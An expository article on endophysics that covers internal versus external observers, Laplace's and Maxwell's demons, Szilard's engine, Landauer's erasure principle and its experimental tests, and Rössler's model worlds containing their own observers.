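# Endophysics: describing a system from inside it, and what this means for models of embedded agents

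## Describing a system from outside and from inside

Endophysics, or "physics from within", is the study of how a physical system looks to an observer who is part of it, and how that view differs from a complete description from outside. This small field took shape in the 1980s and early 1990s among a few physicists, chemists and mathematicians, who drew on much older work about heat, logic and computing machines. Its central question, as Casti (1992) put it in *The Inside Story on Systems, Minds and Mechanisms*, is whether the laws of a system are different for someone inside it than for someone outside.

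A computer simulation illustrates the difference. Suppose a program simulates a room in which a character is trying to find out where a ball is. The programmer can halt the program and print its memory, which contains the ball's exact position and every number that makes up the character. The programmer can also change one of these numbers and resume the program. The character can learn about the ball only through something inside the room, such as a simulated light ray or ruler, and each such contact changes some numbers in him and perhaps some in the ball. If the programmer halts the program for a week, the character notices nothing, because no number changes during the halt.

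Novelists wrote about seeing a world from outside and from inside before physicists had a word for it. In *Endophysik* (1992), the German biochemist Otto Rössler recommends Daniel Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3*, in which an operator can look at a simulated world through the eyes of its inhabitants. One inhabitant grows suspicious and has to be removed because his suspicions spread to others. Later, the operator's own world also begins to look like a simulation, which illustrates how a programmer stands outside one world but inside another.

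### The basic terms

A much smaller world is enough for the definitions. It has three cells, A, B and C, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, A copies B's value, while B and C keep their own.

The *state* of a system is its condition at one time. The state of the three cells can be written as three digits, such as 011 (A is 0, B is 1, C is 1), and there are eight possible states. The *law* is the rule by which the state changes. For example, 011 becomes 111. An *external description* is a complete description of a system by someone who is not part of it and does not disturb it. Anyone can write one for the three cells with pencil and paper.

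After the first step, the value of A always agrees with the value of B. A's value is then a *record*, a state of one part of the system from which the state of something else can be inferred. An *internal observer*, sometimes called an "embedded" or "intrinsic" observer, is a physical subsystem whose state serves as a record. The *interface*, or cut, is the boundary within the system across which influence passes between observer and observed. In this world it lies between A and B, and influence crosses it in only one direction.

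An *internal description* is what a part of a system can establish about the system using only means available inside it. Suppose A holds a 1 after the first step. The state is then 110 or 111, so B must be 1, but C remains undetermined however many more steps follow. A's starting value is also lost, because 011 and 111 both lead to 111. An outside observer may have written that value down, but no cell still holds it.

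Cell A is a poor observer because it holds a value but not the law, and nobody could conclude anything from the value without the law. A better observer would need more cells to store the law and to reason, and those cells would also be part of the state.

Whether an observer is internal or external depends on its means of observation, not its location. The physicist Karl Svozil (1992), in *The "Physics" of Automaton Universes*, explains perception "from within" as perception by the methods and procedures available in that universe. A ghost that hovered in the middle of the simulated room and read off every position without touching anything would therefore be an external describer, while a thermometer on the wall is an internal observer.

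Which side of an interface counts as the observer is less clear than the three cells suggest. Influence usually crosses in both directions, and according to Svozil's *Physical Unknowables*, the division into observer and object is then a convention, in which people tend to call one side the measuring apparatus if it is larger and has a conscious person attached. Jaroszkiewicz (2018), in *Contextual completeness and a classification scheme for theories*, assumes that the same physical laws govern both sides, and the object of one observation can be the observer in another. On this account, observers are distinctive because they have memory and an internal sense of time, and because of how they use what they have recorded. The definition above requires only the record, not consciousness, so a result about internal observers applies to a camera as much as to a person.

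### Laplace's demon

The most famous external describer is an intelligence that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in the early nineteenth century, which later writers call Laplace's demon. It knows, at one instant, all the forces of nature and the situation of everything in nature, and it is vast enough to analyse these data. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know both the past and the future. In modern notation, if *x* is the present state and *F* is the law that carries each state to the next, the demon finds the state after *n* steps by applying *F* *n* times, starting from *x*. If *F* is reversible, the demon can also run it backwards.

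Laplace imagined his demon without a body. It takes up no space, uses no resources to acquire its knowledge, and calculates instantly. None of this would be true of a demon built from parts of the world it predicts.

The demon must now get its data through an interface. Each measurement is a physical contact, which may disturb the thing measured and certainly changes the demon, since otherwise there would be no record. The demon's memory is part of the system's state, so a complete description of that state has to include the memory that contains the description. This self-reference brings into physics arguments like Kurt Gödel's proof that a sufficiently rich system of arithmetic contains truths it cannot prove.

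Calculation also takes time. Svozil recalls an example that the philosopher Karl Popper borrowed from Bertrand Russell, in which Tristram Shandy, the hero of Laurence Sterne's novel, writes his autobiography more slowly than he lives. If he needs a year to describe one day, then after ten years he has described ten days, and the backlog keeps growing as he writes. A demon that tracks every particle, including its own, may fall behind in the same way. This problem applies only to complete descriptions. Astronomers can forecast eclipses centuries ahead with modest equipment because they can leave out nearly everything about the state of the solar system.

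Rössler (1992), in *Chaos and Endophysics*, points out that even a classical future is unpredictable from inside when the motion is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting state grow rapidly. If an error doubles at each step, an error of one unit in the tenth decimal place exceeds a whole unit after 34 steps. Someone running the chaotic system on a computer avoids this problem because the same starting numbers give the same run every time. This advantage comes from exact access to the state, which a programmer has by being outside the simulation. A scientist watching a chaotic pendulum from across the laboratory is also outside the system but lacks that access, and so cannot predict the pendulum for long either.

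These obstacles don't make the world less deterministic. In the three-cell world, the law completely fixes C's future, yet A cannot predict it. This is possible because predictability depends on who is predicting and with what means, while determinism concerns how states follow one another.

A programmer can observe a simulated world from outside, but is still an internal observer of the larger world that contains the computer. According to Ars Electronica's *Introduction to the Symposium*, written for a 1992 meeting on endophysics in Linz, only those outside a nontrivial universe can describe it completely. A programmer can print out an external description of a model world, but nobody has one of the actual universe, so Rössler studied model worlds that contain their own observers.

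### Boscovich's shrinking world

No observer inside a system can detect certain facts about it, however good the instruments. Roger Boscovich, a Jesuit mathematician and astronomer, gave the classic example around 1755. Suppose that every distance in the universe shrinks while all angles and proportions stay the same. The observers and their measuring rods shrink too, so Boscovich concluded that the observers' impressions would not change. The same holds if all directions turn through the same angle, and in general for any motion that the observers share with the whole universe.

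A one-metre rod fits twice along a two-metre table. If both shrink to half their length, the rod still fits twice. The inhabitants measure only the ratio of the two lengths, which is the same in the large world and the small one. An outside observer whose rod has not shrunk can tell these two states apart, but the inhabitants cannot.

The conclusion holds only if everything relevant changes together, including forces and clocks. Suppose lengths halve while masses and the strength of gravity stay the same. The pull at the Earth's surface becomes four times as strong, and a pendulum, now half as long, swings about 2.8 times as fast. A clock that works on some other principle might not speed up by the same factor, in which case the inhabitants could discover the change by comparing the two. Boscovich's argument therefore shows that an internal observer can learn about size, but only by comparison,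 and cannot detect a change that leaves every comparison the same.

This bears on Casti's question about laws. The three-cell world has one law for all observers, but an inhabitant may find different regularities from an outside observer and write those down as laws. Often the observer's position makes no difference. Rössler's example is Newton's theory of the heavenly bodies, which serves an astronomer equally well whether or not he lives on one of them. Endophysics studies the cases where being inside the system does change what an observer finds.

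### Where the name comes from

Rössler first spoke of "physics from outside" and "physics from inside". By his account, the American physicist David Finkelstein accepted both terms and proposed "exophysics" and "endophysics" as handier names. Finkelstein made the proposal in a letter, and Rössler's book *Endophysics* has a chapter on it.

The idea has no such clear starting date. In *Computational universes*, Svozil says that it is hard to pinpoint who first formulated the concept of an embedded observer, and mentions Boscovich and a 1978 paper by the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli as forerunners. Svozil had been working on the concept independently, and was "almost shocked" at the Linz meeting by how closely Rössler's thoughts resembled his own. But Rössler concentrated on the interface, while Svozil concentrated on worked examples of machines and of clocks inside simulated worlds. People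 trained in mathematical systems theory, including Casti, found the embedded observer familiar, almost self-evident.

### Reference frames and subjectivity

Endophysics differs from relativity theory because no formula converts internal and external descriptions into each other without loss. In relativity, a reference frame is a system of clocks and rulers by which an observer assigns times and places to events. Two observers in relative motion assign different times and places, but the Lorentz transformation converts either observer's figures into the other's without losing any information. But the value of C cannot be calculated from the 1 in cell A.

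Endophysics and relativity overlap because Einstein allowed his observers to define time and length only by operations they could carry out within the system. Svozil shows both the overlap and the difference with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change step by step according to a fixed local rule. Signals travel along the row at one cell per step. Clock A sends a signal to clock B, which returns it at once, and the clocks count as synchronised if the trips out and back take equally long by their readings. Svozil synchronises two clocks at rest on the row and then considers a pair that moves along it by one cell every three steps. If the moving clocks keep the settings used at rest, the signal leaves A at 1, reaches B at 4 and returns to A at 5, so the trip out takes three ticks and the trip back takes one. The moving observers put clock A forward by one tick, read 2, 4 and 6, and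 so have a consistent time of their own.

The resting and moving observers have different frames, but all of them are inside the program. The programmer sees the row of cells itself and can tell which clocks are at rest on it. The inhabitants cannot, provided they work at scales too large for single cells to show. An inhabitant can change frames by starting to move, but he cannot get outside the program that way.

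The other confusion is with the claim that reality is subjective, that it depends on what someone thinks or feels. Rössler's language makes this confusion easy, because he writes that many properties of a world would be objective only "relative to the observer", and calls the sum of them the paranoid part of physics. He nevertheless wanted an objective physics, and thought he could reach it by explicitly including the observer in a larger picture, which would then no longer depend on the observer. What A can record about B depends on how the three cells are wired, not on anyone's opinion. Any other cell with the same wiring would hold the same record, and an outsider can work out that record in advance.

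Jaroszkiewicz goes further than Rössler and holds that a physical statement is true or false only relative to a context, which includes the apparatus and an observer to whom the statement matters. An external description of our own universe would then be meaningless rather than just inaccessible. The results of endophysics do not depend on who is right, because they can be stated about models, which do have an external description.

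### The opposite usage

In the literature on quantum theory, the two prefixes have nearly the opposite sense. In *Endo- and exo-theories of matter* (1994), the Swiss chemist Hans Primas uses "endophysics" for the universal laws of matter as they hold apart from any observation. Endophysics in this sense is simple in structure and "non-operational", meaning that it does not describe anything one could do in a laboratory. Experiments and empirical reality belong to exophysics. Primas holds that once a context has been chosen, there is a mathematically well-defined way to get from the endophysical theory to the exophysical one. He considers the reverse problem ill-posed, because no amount of experimental data will by itself yield the underlying theory.

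The German physicist Harald Atmanspacher (1998), in *Exophysics, Endophysics, and Beyond*, likewise used the pair for two concepts of quantum reality, "exo" for the local reality of common sense and "endo" for a holistic, nonlocal one. His earlier *Quantum Endophysics and Irreversibility of Entangled Systems* (1992) still used "endodescription" to mean a description from an internal viewpoint.

The reversal is understandable, because in Rössler's usage the prefix gives the position of the observer, who is inside or outside the system. In Primas's usage it is more naturally read as describing the object, which has an inner nature of its own and an outward appearance to those who experiment on it. Primas's endophysics therefore corresponds roughly to an external description, though one that nobody can obtain by measurement. From here on, "exo" means external and "endo" means internal, as in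 Rössler and Finkelstein, and both refer to the describer's position.

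## Maxwell's demon and the observer as a physical object

In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined an observer much more limited than Laplace's. It watches the molecules of a gas and works a small door, which seems to let it break the second law of thermodynamics. Later writers called it Maxwell's demon. Physicists who tried to explain why it must fail began to treat an observer as a machine with a memory.

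According to the second law, heat does not pass by itself from a colder body to a hotter one, and no engine can run indefinitely just by cooling its surroundings. The law also means that the total *entropy* of an isolated system never falls. When a body at temperature *T* slowly takes in heat *Q*, its entropy rises by *Q*/*T*. Entropy also depends on the number of microscopic states a system could be in. If there are *W* equally likely states, the entropy is *k* ln *W*, where ln is the natural logarithm and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Halving the number of possible states therefore lowers the entropy by *k* ln 2.

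### The being at the door

The molecules in a vessel of air at uniform temperature move at very different speeds. In *Limitation of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, a passage from his textbook *Theory of Heat* (1871), Maxwell imagines such a vessel divided into two parts, A and B, by a wall with a small hole. A being who can see individual molecules opens and closes the hole so that only fast molecules pass from A to B and only slow ones from B to A. B grows hotter and A colder, although the being has done no work on the gas. An engine could then run on the temperature difference.

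Maxwell had first described the being in a letter to the physicist Peter Guthrie Tait, which Kastner (2025) quotes at length in *Maxwell's Demon*. In the letter, A starts out as the hotter side, and the being swaps molecules one for one, so the number on each side stays the same. Suppose A holds three molecules with energies of 2, 6 and 10 units, and B holds three with energies of 1, 5 and 9. The being lets the molecule with energy 2 into B and the one with energy 9 into A. The average energy in A rises from 6 to 8.3 and the average in B falls from 5 to 2.7, while the total energy remains 33.

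Maxwell proposed the demon as a thought experiment to show that the second law is certain only for people who handle matter in bulk and must use averages because they cannot follow individual molecules. What counts as a law would then depend partly on what the observer can do, which is why Rössler lists Maxwell among the forerunners of endophysics.

Maxwell called his being "essentially finite", which distinguishes it from Laplace's demon. But in the letter it knows the molecules' paths and speeds "by simple inspection", and its door has no mass. Like the ghost in the simulated room, it observes without touching anything, but it also acts on the gas from inside. An observer built from parts of the same world may not be able to do both.

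In 1912, the Polish physicist Marian Smoluchowski tried to replace the demon with ordinary parts. *Thermodynamics not Information and Computation defeats Maxwell's Demon* (Norton, 2026) describes Smoluchowski's trapdoor, which has a weak spring and opens in only one direction, so that fast molecules can push through it but cannot return. But a door light enough for a single molecule to push open also flaps about by itself at the temperature of the gas, and lets molecules through both ways. Smoluchowski concluded that no automatic device of this kind would work permanently, but he thought one might if intelligent beings operated it.

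### Szilard's one-molecule engine

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard studied the case of the intelligent operator. According to Still's *To Work is to Think*, he completed the work in 1922, but it was published only years later. Szilard's *On the Decrease of Entropy in a Thermodynamic System* (1929) reduces the gas to one molecule in a closed cylinder. Contact with a large heat reservoir keeps the cylinder's walls at temperature *T*.

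The operator slides a partition into the middle of the cylinder, which traps the molecule in one half, and notes which half. The partition can move along the cylinder like a piston. The operator connects it to a weight so that the weight rises when the piston moves towards the empty half. The molecule keeps striking the piston and slowly drives it to the end of the cylinder. The molecule loses some energy with each push and regains it from the warm walls. At the end the operator removes the piston, the molecule can move through the whole cylinder again, and the cycle can restart.

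A gas of one molecule in a volume *v* exerts an average pressure of *kT*/*v*. As the gas expands from half the cylinder's volume, *V*/2, to the whole of it, *V*, it does the work

∫ (*kT*/*v*) d*v* = *kT* ln (*V* ÷ *V*/2) = *kT* ln 2.

At 300 K, about room temperature, *kT* is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so each cycle yields 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At a million cycles per second, the engine would need more than a thousand years to lift a one-gram weight by one centimetre. But the amount hardly matters, because the engine takes heat from a single reservoir and turns all of it into work. The reservoir loses *k* ln 2 of entropy each cycle, and nothing described so far offsets the loss.

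The operator contributes only the choice of direction. If he guesses wrong, the molecule and the weight push the piston the same way, and the weight drops. Szilard compares an engine without an informed operator to a game of chance, in which a player wins now and then but cannot expect a profit. The average yield also depends on how uncertain the molecule's position is before the operator measures it. With the partition a quarter of the way along, the molecule is in the small part one time in four and then yields *kT* ln 4, or 1.39 *kT*. The other three times it yields 0.29 *kT*. The average is 0.56 *kT*, compared with 0.69 *kT* for equal halves.

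Szilard then removes the man from the description, since all that matters about him is that the molecule's position at one moment sets the position of a lever, which steers the piston and stays where it is while the molecule moves on. Szilard calls any such coupling a measurement, meaning that a quantity *y* takes a value that depends on *x* and keeps it after *x* has changed. The lever's position is a record in the same sense as the value of cell A in the three-cell world. Szilard calls this ability to keep a value "a sort of a memory faculty", and a system can have it without being alive.

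### Paying for the measurement

If the second law holds for the engine and its operator together, something in the cycle must create at least *k* ln 2 of entropy on average. Szilard assigned this cost to the measurement. He also worked out how the cost may be divided between the two possible results. If one result creates entropy *S*₁ and the other *S*₂, then

e^(−*S*₁/*k*) + e^(−*S*₂/*k*) ≤ 1.

This holds with equality when *S*₁ and *S*₂ are both *k* ln 2, since each term is then one half. One result can produce less entropy than this only if the other produces more. If *S*₁ is 0.1 *k*, for example, *S*₂ must be at least 2.35 *k*.

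Szilard derived this inequality by assuming the second law, so it is not independent evidence for that law. He therefore also calculated how much entropy a lifeless measuring device creates. In this device, a small body becomes cold or hot depending on the position of a pointer and keeps that temperature after the pointer moves. The device creates exactly the amount of entropy the inequality requires. In this calculation, however, the entropy rises when the body returns to its original temperature, ready for the next measurement, and not when it records the reading.

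The French physicist Léon Brillouin argued that the demon creates entropy when it observes molecules. *Exorcist XIV* (Earman and Norton, 1999) describes his best-known example, from 1951, in which the demon detects molecules with a torch. The vessel already contains heat radiation, so the demon can notice the torchlight only if each quantum of light carries enough energy to stand out. When a detector absorbs the light, that energy becomes waste heat, which creates more entropy than the demon can remove by sorting molecules at the door. A quantum of green light, for example, carries more than a hundred times the work that Szilard's engine yields per cycle at room temperature. But Brillouin's calculation covers only one way of finding a molecule, and a demon might use another.

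Kastner still attributes the entropy increase to measurement, but for different reasons. She calls Szilard's argument circular and faults Brillouin for leaving out the quantum uncertainty principle, which limits how sharply position and momentum can be defined together. In her view, the demon fails because of this principle, since the molecules do not have the exact properties it is supposed to find. This is a minority position, as most physicists who wrote about the demon after the 1980s attributed the entropy increase to the demon's memory.

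### Paying to forget

In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer asked how much heat a computer has to give off. Some of a computer's operations are *logically irreversible*, meaning that their output does not determine their input. Resetting a memory cell to 0 is the simplest example, since a 0 and a 1 both become 0. At the level of atoms, the laws of motion never merge two different states into one. The difference between the old 0 and the old 1 must therefore pass into other parts of the machine or its surroundings, usually as heat. According to *Landauer's principle*, erasing one bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 adds at least *k* ln 2 of entropy to the surroundings, or *kT* ln 2 of heat.

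A second one-molecule box shows where the heat comes from. The molecule represents 0 when a partition traps it in the left half and 1 when it is trapped in the right half. To erase the bit without checking its value, one removes the partition, lets the molecule move through the whole box and then pushes it into the left half with a piston. The compression takes *kT* ln 2 of work, which leaves through the walls as heat.

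Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett applied this to the demon in 1982. He argued that a measurement need not dissipate any energy if the demon writes the result on a blank memory. *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2003) explains that copying onto a blank register loses no information, because the copy can always be removed again by comparing it with the original.

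Both cases occur in the three-cell world, where A copies B. If A is known to start at 0, there are four possible starting states, and the first step takes them to four different states, so no record is destroyed. If A may start with either value, there are eight possible starting states, and the same step merges them in pairs into four, destroying the record held in A.

In Bennett's account, one cycle of Szilard's engine goes as follows:

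| Step | Molecule | Demon's memory | Work gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | anywhere | blank | 0 |
| Insert partition | in one half | blank | 0 |
| Measure | in one half | names that half | 0 |
| Expand | anywhere | names a half the molecule has left | *kT* ln 2 |
| Erase | anywhere | blank | −*kT* ln 2 |

After the expansion, the molecule is back in its initial state, but the demon's memory still holds the measurement result. A demon with blank memory to spare can postpone erasing old results and extract net work until the memory is full. With a gigabyte of memory, or eight billion bits, it would gain about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules at room temperature. After that it must erase old results to continue, and the work needed to erase them cancels the gain.

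Earman and Norton proposed a way for the demon to reset its memory without erasing it. In their scheme, the demon follows one routine when it finds the molecule on the left and another when it finds it on the right. The right-hand routine can end with an instruction to change the memory from "right" to "left". Since this routine runs only when the memory contains "right", the instruction changes a known value, which need not dissipate any heat. Bennett replied that both routines must then return to the same first instruction of the next cycle. Until they do, the demon's place in its program still shows which routine it has just run, and so acts as a second record of the measurement. This record is erased when the two paths join, and the demon must dissipate heat at that step.

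### Experiments on erasure

Bérut and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental Verification of Landauer's Principle Linking Information and Thermodynamics*, made a one-bit memory from a glass bead about two micrometres across, suspended in water. A laser held the bead in one of two neighbouring wells, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier between the wells, pushed the bead towards one side and raised the barrier again. They tracked the bead's motion and calculated the heat it gave off. The average heat fell towards Landauer's bound as the erasure cycles grew longer.

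Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-Precision Test of Landauer's Principle in a Feedback Trap*, measured an average work of 0.71 ± 0.03 *kT* for very slow erasure. The predicted value is 0.69 *kT*. They also found that they could move the particle in a similar way reversibly if they did not merge the two states. This suggests that the work is needed to merge the states, not to move the particle. In 2021 Dago and colleagues used a tiny vibrating lever instead of a bead and came within 1 per cent of the bound in erasures as short as a tenth of a second.

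In the journal *Inference* (2019), supporters of Landauer's principle cited experimental tests to counter Norton's criticisms. The measurements support the principle's prediction of the work required for this kind of erasure, but they include only the work done on the particle, not the far larger energy consumption of the lasers and electronics. They also cannot settle whether erasure is why demons fail, which is the point Earman and Norton dispute.

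### Does information explain anything here?

Earman and Norton assume that the demon is itself a physical system, so the gas and demon together form a larger one. In the case they call "sound", the second law holds for this larger system. That alone means the demon fails, and a principle about information adds nothing. In the case they call "profound", the law does not hold for the larger system, and a principle about information could save it only with independent support, which they do not find in the literature.

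Bennett concedes much of this, including that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but he defends it as an explanation. People who hear of the demon want to know at which step it fails, and he thinks several great physicists looked at the wrong step because they believed that acquiring information always dissipates energy.

A stronger reply is to derive the second law instead of assuming it. Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, does this for averages over many runs. His premises are the standard reversible laws of motion and heat reservoirs that start in thermal equilibrium, with no correlation to the system. He then proves that when one procedure takes *n* distinguishable states to the same final state, the dissipations δ₁ to δₙ, which measure the entropy cost that nothing can recover, satisfy

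e^(−δ₁/*k*) + … + e^(−δₙ/*k*) ≤ 1.

For two states, Myrvold's inequality has the same form as Szilard's, but its terms correspond to the two values that an erasure removes rather than the two results of a measurement.

Norton thinks such derivations support his position, but he prefers a shorter argument from Liouville's theorem, according to which the standard laws of motion preserve the volume that a set of possible states occupies. In a simplified version, the molecule is on the left or the right before the measurement, and the memory is blank. A successful demon would turn both of these states into the same one, say with the molecule on the left and the memory blank again. A reversible law cannot turn two states into one, so a trace of the difference must remain in the demon or its surroundings.

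This argument does not involve information, and it also covers Smoluchowski's trapdoor, where it is hard to say what would count as a memory. It assumes that the demon and the gas obey the same reversible, volume-preserving law. Earman and Norton show why this assumption matters with a hypothetical force, proposed by Zhang and Zhang, that depends on a molecule's velocity and does not preserve volume. The force sorts molecules without any part that gathers or stores information. Earman and Norton are therefore more convincing about what excludes the demon, though Bennett's bookkeeping remains useful for finding where entropy increases in a particular machine.

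The counting argument also shows why the definition of erasure matters. Norton (2025), in *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, distinguishes erasures that leave the surroundings in the same state whatever the bit's value was from those that may leave them in different states. He finds a minimum dissipation only for the first kind. In the second kind, the memory is blank, but the record may have moved to the surroundings.

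### Jitter, and who works the controls

Norton has a further objection, which would make the argument about *k* ln 2 irrelevant in practice. Every part of a molecule-sized machine jitters with heat, as Smoluchowski's trapdoor does, and the jitter can undo any step that the machine has just completed. Making a step 20 times as likely to complete as to reverse creates *k* ln 20 of entropy, or about 3 *k*. That is more than four times the amount by which Szilard's engine reduces entropy in a cycle, and the engine has many steps. *Too Good to Be True* (Norton, 2026) applies this objection to Bennett's designs for measurement that creates no entropy, one of which uses a delicately balanced keel that tips towards the side where the molecule is. Norton argues that if a single molecule can tip the keel, its repeated impacts will also set the keel rocking wildly, so the keel's position won't show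 which side the molecule is on.

Myrvold, however, argues that jitter does not prevent a process from coming as close to reversible as one likes. Myrvold and Norton (2023) nevertheless call their analyses compatible in *On Norton's “…Shook…” and Myrvold's “Shakin'…”*. One relevant difference is where each draws the boundary of the system. In Myrvold's set-up, something outside the system moves the walls and fields on a fixed schedule, and the calculation leaves it out. Norton asks how much dissipation is needed to make each step happen. An analysis of a demon that runs entirely on its own parts has to include the demon's controls.

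### The demon as an internal observer

The Austrian artist and theorist Peter Weibel connects this history to endophysics in *The Noise of the Observer* by treating the demon as an internal observer. The description fits Szilard's and Bennett's demons better than Maxwell's. Maxwell's demon knows the molecules by inspection, whereas theirs knows only what some part of it has recorded. That part has a limited number of states and obeys the same laws as the gas. Earman and Norton also accept this much, since their objection starts by treating the demon as a physical system.

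These arguments limit what the demon can gain from its measurements and how often it can reuse its memory, but not what it can find out about the gas. In Szilard's engine, it needs only one bit of memory to record which half of the cylinder the molecule is in. The demon also has to observe only the molecule, never itself. Bennett includes the demon's memory when he adds up the entropy, but he is describing the whole machine from outside. If the demon had to record the complete state of the cylinder and its own memory together, it would face the same self-reference as a Laplace's demon with a body. The heat released by erasing a bit does not determine whether such a record is possible.

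## Model worlds with observers inside them

Maxwell's demon fails if it belongs to the same world as the molecules it sorts, but a programmer who simulates a gas can do the demon's work from outside. Rössler described how the programmer could change the tenth decimal place of one molecule's position at a well-chosen moment, or drain a little energy from the trapdoor so that it stops flapping, which nobody inside the simulation would notice. Either change extracts work from a gas at uniform temperature. Szilard's and Brillouin's arguments do not exclude this, because they concern a demon that is part of the gas's world. Rössler therefore considered the second law endophysical, meaning that it constrains the inhabitants of a world but not someone outside it.

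### The double approach

Nobody can do the same with the actual universe, because nobody can leave it. Rössler's workaround, which he called the "double approach", was to build a model world one level below our own. The builder chooses a law, adds an observer specified down to the last particle, and runs the world. The builder then works out what the observer can learn about the rest of the world and compares this with a printout of the complete state. Any difference must come from the observer's position and make-up.

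Weibel (1992), in *The World from Within*, calls model worlds with observers inside them the only scientific way to find out whether our own world also has an outside. Such models cannot settle the question alone, because even if one shows that a certain kind of observer would get a distorted view, physicists would still need evidence that they are observers of that kind.

Rössler divided endophysics into a general and a special part. In the general part, he looked for limits that apply to every internal observer, using Gödel's proof as his model. The special part deals with particular observers and requires a theory of how they work, so physics "becomes dependent on brain theory", as Ars Electronica summarised it. Most of what Rössler proposed about quantum mechanics belongs to the special part, so it is only as reliable as his assumptions about the observer.

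He wanted a world with a reversible law, like the laws of motion in our own, and an observer built from the same particles as everything else. None of the existing model worlds had both. In John Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. A grid with a single living cell and an empty grid both lead to an empty grid, so the law is not reversible. Edward Fredkin had designed a reversible cellular automaton in which clusters of cells attracted each other somewhat as charged particles do. But each cluster took up hundreds of cells, and an observer would have needed many clusters.

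### A gas that contains a nerve cell

Rössler, who died in October 2026 at 86, trained as a physician before becoming a professor of theoretical biochemistry. He made his name in chaos theory, and SWP's *Nachruf auf Otto E. Rössler* (2026) describes him as at one time the most famous scientist at the University of Tübingen. The observer in his model is an *excitable system*, which rests until a stimulus exceeds a threshold, then produces a full pulse and recovers, as a nerve cell does.

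In one version of the model, a computer calculates the motion of every particle in a fluid. Part of the fluid is the excitable system, and the object is a single particle elsewhere. Between them, a cooled amplifier driven by gas pressure turns the particle's tiny push into one large enough to trigger a pulse. The observer's record is whether the excitable system has fired.

Rössler's simplest world has only one dimension, so that all its particles move along a line. Its law takes the form of a *Hamiltonian*, a formula for the total energy from which all the motions follow. For identical particles with positions *x*, momenta *p* and mass *m*, a Hamiltonian of the standard kind is

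*H* = Σ *p*ᵢ²/2*m* + Σ *V*(|*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|),

where *V* is the energy of each pair at a given distance. Two symmetries can be read directly from the formula. If every momentum changes sign, the squares stay the same, so any motion the law allows can also run backwards. If two identical particles swap places and momenta, the sums contain the same terms in a different order, so nothing physical has changed.

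An excitable system behaves irreversibly because it never reabsorbs a spent pulse. Rössler's "formal brains" were therefore to be *dissipative structures*, the chemist Ilya Prigogine's term for patterns that persist only while energy flows through them, such as a candle flame. Large numbers of particles can behave this way under a reversible law, just as a gas can spread through a room. Rössler had found something similar in a very small system. His *Macroscopic behavior in a simple chaotic Hamiltonian system* (1983) describes a system with only two position variables that has a kind of equilibrium and very rarely leaves it. He actually constructed this system, but it did not measure anything.

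### From identical particles to the Schrödinger equation

Rössler's most ambitious claim was that such an observer would find quantum mechanics in a world that has none. He began with the exchange of identical particles, which he called the *Gibbs symmetry* after the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs. Suppose two identical beads sit opposite each other on a ring and go round once every 12 seconds. A programmer who has numbered them finds bead 1 back in its place after 12 seconds. But the beads have swapped places after 6 seconds, and for anything inside that world this is already the original state. An observer built from identical particles therefore has fewer distinct states than the programmer's numbering suggests, and returns to them sooner.

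The beads can go round clockwise or anticlockwise, and each motion is the time reversal of the other. Rössler considered an observer whose microscopic motions all fall into two such classes, each containing the reversals of the motions in the other. He thought this was only a slight idealisation, and had in mind oscillators with equal periods. The observer keeps jumping between the classes but, according to Rössler, attributes the jumps to the outside world, where cause and effect seem to swap places rapidly. He held that nothing, not even large-scale written records, could correct this impression.

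The reasoning resembles Boscovich's argument about the shrinking universe. If everything in a world ran backwards, observers included, no inhabitant could tell. Reversing only the observer should therefore look the same from inside as reversing only the rest of the world. But an observer that runs backwards also loses its records. Suppose it counts 1, 2, 3 as an object passes three marks, then runs backwards to 1 while the object moves on to the fifth mark. It now holds a 1 and no trace of having counted to 3, so it has no basis for concluding that the object turned round. To notice a succession of reversals, it needs a memory that does not reverse. But then only part of the observer has reversed, and the symmetry no longer guarantees that it sees what it would have seen if the rest of the world had reversed instead.

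The remaining steps lead to the *Schrödinger equation*, the basic law of quantum mechanics. The English physicist Norman Campbell had postulated that the direction of time fluctuates rapidly at the smallest scale. Rössler took the apparent reversals to be Campbell's fluctuations, then turned to a theory that the mathematician Edward Nelson published in 1966. Nelson assumed that a particle of mass *m* jitters like a pollen grain in water, but without friction, and spreads at a rate given by the diffusion coefficient *D* = *ħ*/2*m*, where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The particle's path is too jagged to have an ordinary velocity, so Nelson used two averages, one for where the particle goes next and one for where it has just come from. He combined them in a way that treats both directions of time alike, applied Newton's law of force to the result, and obtained the Schrödinger equation.

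A simplified calculation shows why flickering time might produce such jitter. If an object moves steadily at speed *v*, but its apparent direction is forwards or backwards at random in each interval τ, it seems to take random steps of length *v*τ. This amounts to diffusion with *D* = *v*²τ/2. For an electron moving at a million metres per second, *D* equals Nelson's value if τ is about 10⁻¹⁶ seconds. For an electron ten times slower, τ would have to be a hundred times longer. But τ is a property of the observer, so it cannot depend on which electron the observer is watching. A full derivation would have to explain why one observer finds the same value of Planck's constant for fast and slow particles.

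The two symmetries are exact properties of the model. Nelson's step is mathematics, although the physicist Timothy Wallstrom pointed out in 1989 that it needs an extra condition on the wave function to yield exactly the solutions of quantum mechanics. The step between them, from a flickering observer to a particle that appears to jitter in Nelson's way, is a conjecture.

### The unsolved interface

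In 1992, Rössler wrote that nobody had yet simulated an explicit model world with a reversible law, and that the problem of extracting the interface was "currently unsolved" even in oversimplified cases with very few dimensions. He thought running such a world was easier than observing it "with the eyes of the inhabitants". Yet the programme of the Linz meeting that year presented Campbell's postulate as an implication of the exchange symmetry, with the Schrödinger equation as a corollary, though it also stated that the relevant endophysics was "still largely unknown".

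One kind of interface is easy to extract in principle. The programmer runs the world many times from different starting states and notes where the object is each time the observer fires. The results form a table of what the observer's record implies about the object, just as the value of cell A implies the value of B in the three-cell world. The table contains no time reversals unless the record itself shows them. Rössler also needed a rule for how the observer's microscopic motions affect how the world appears to it, and he had no method for obtaining one.

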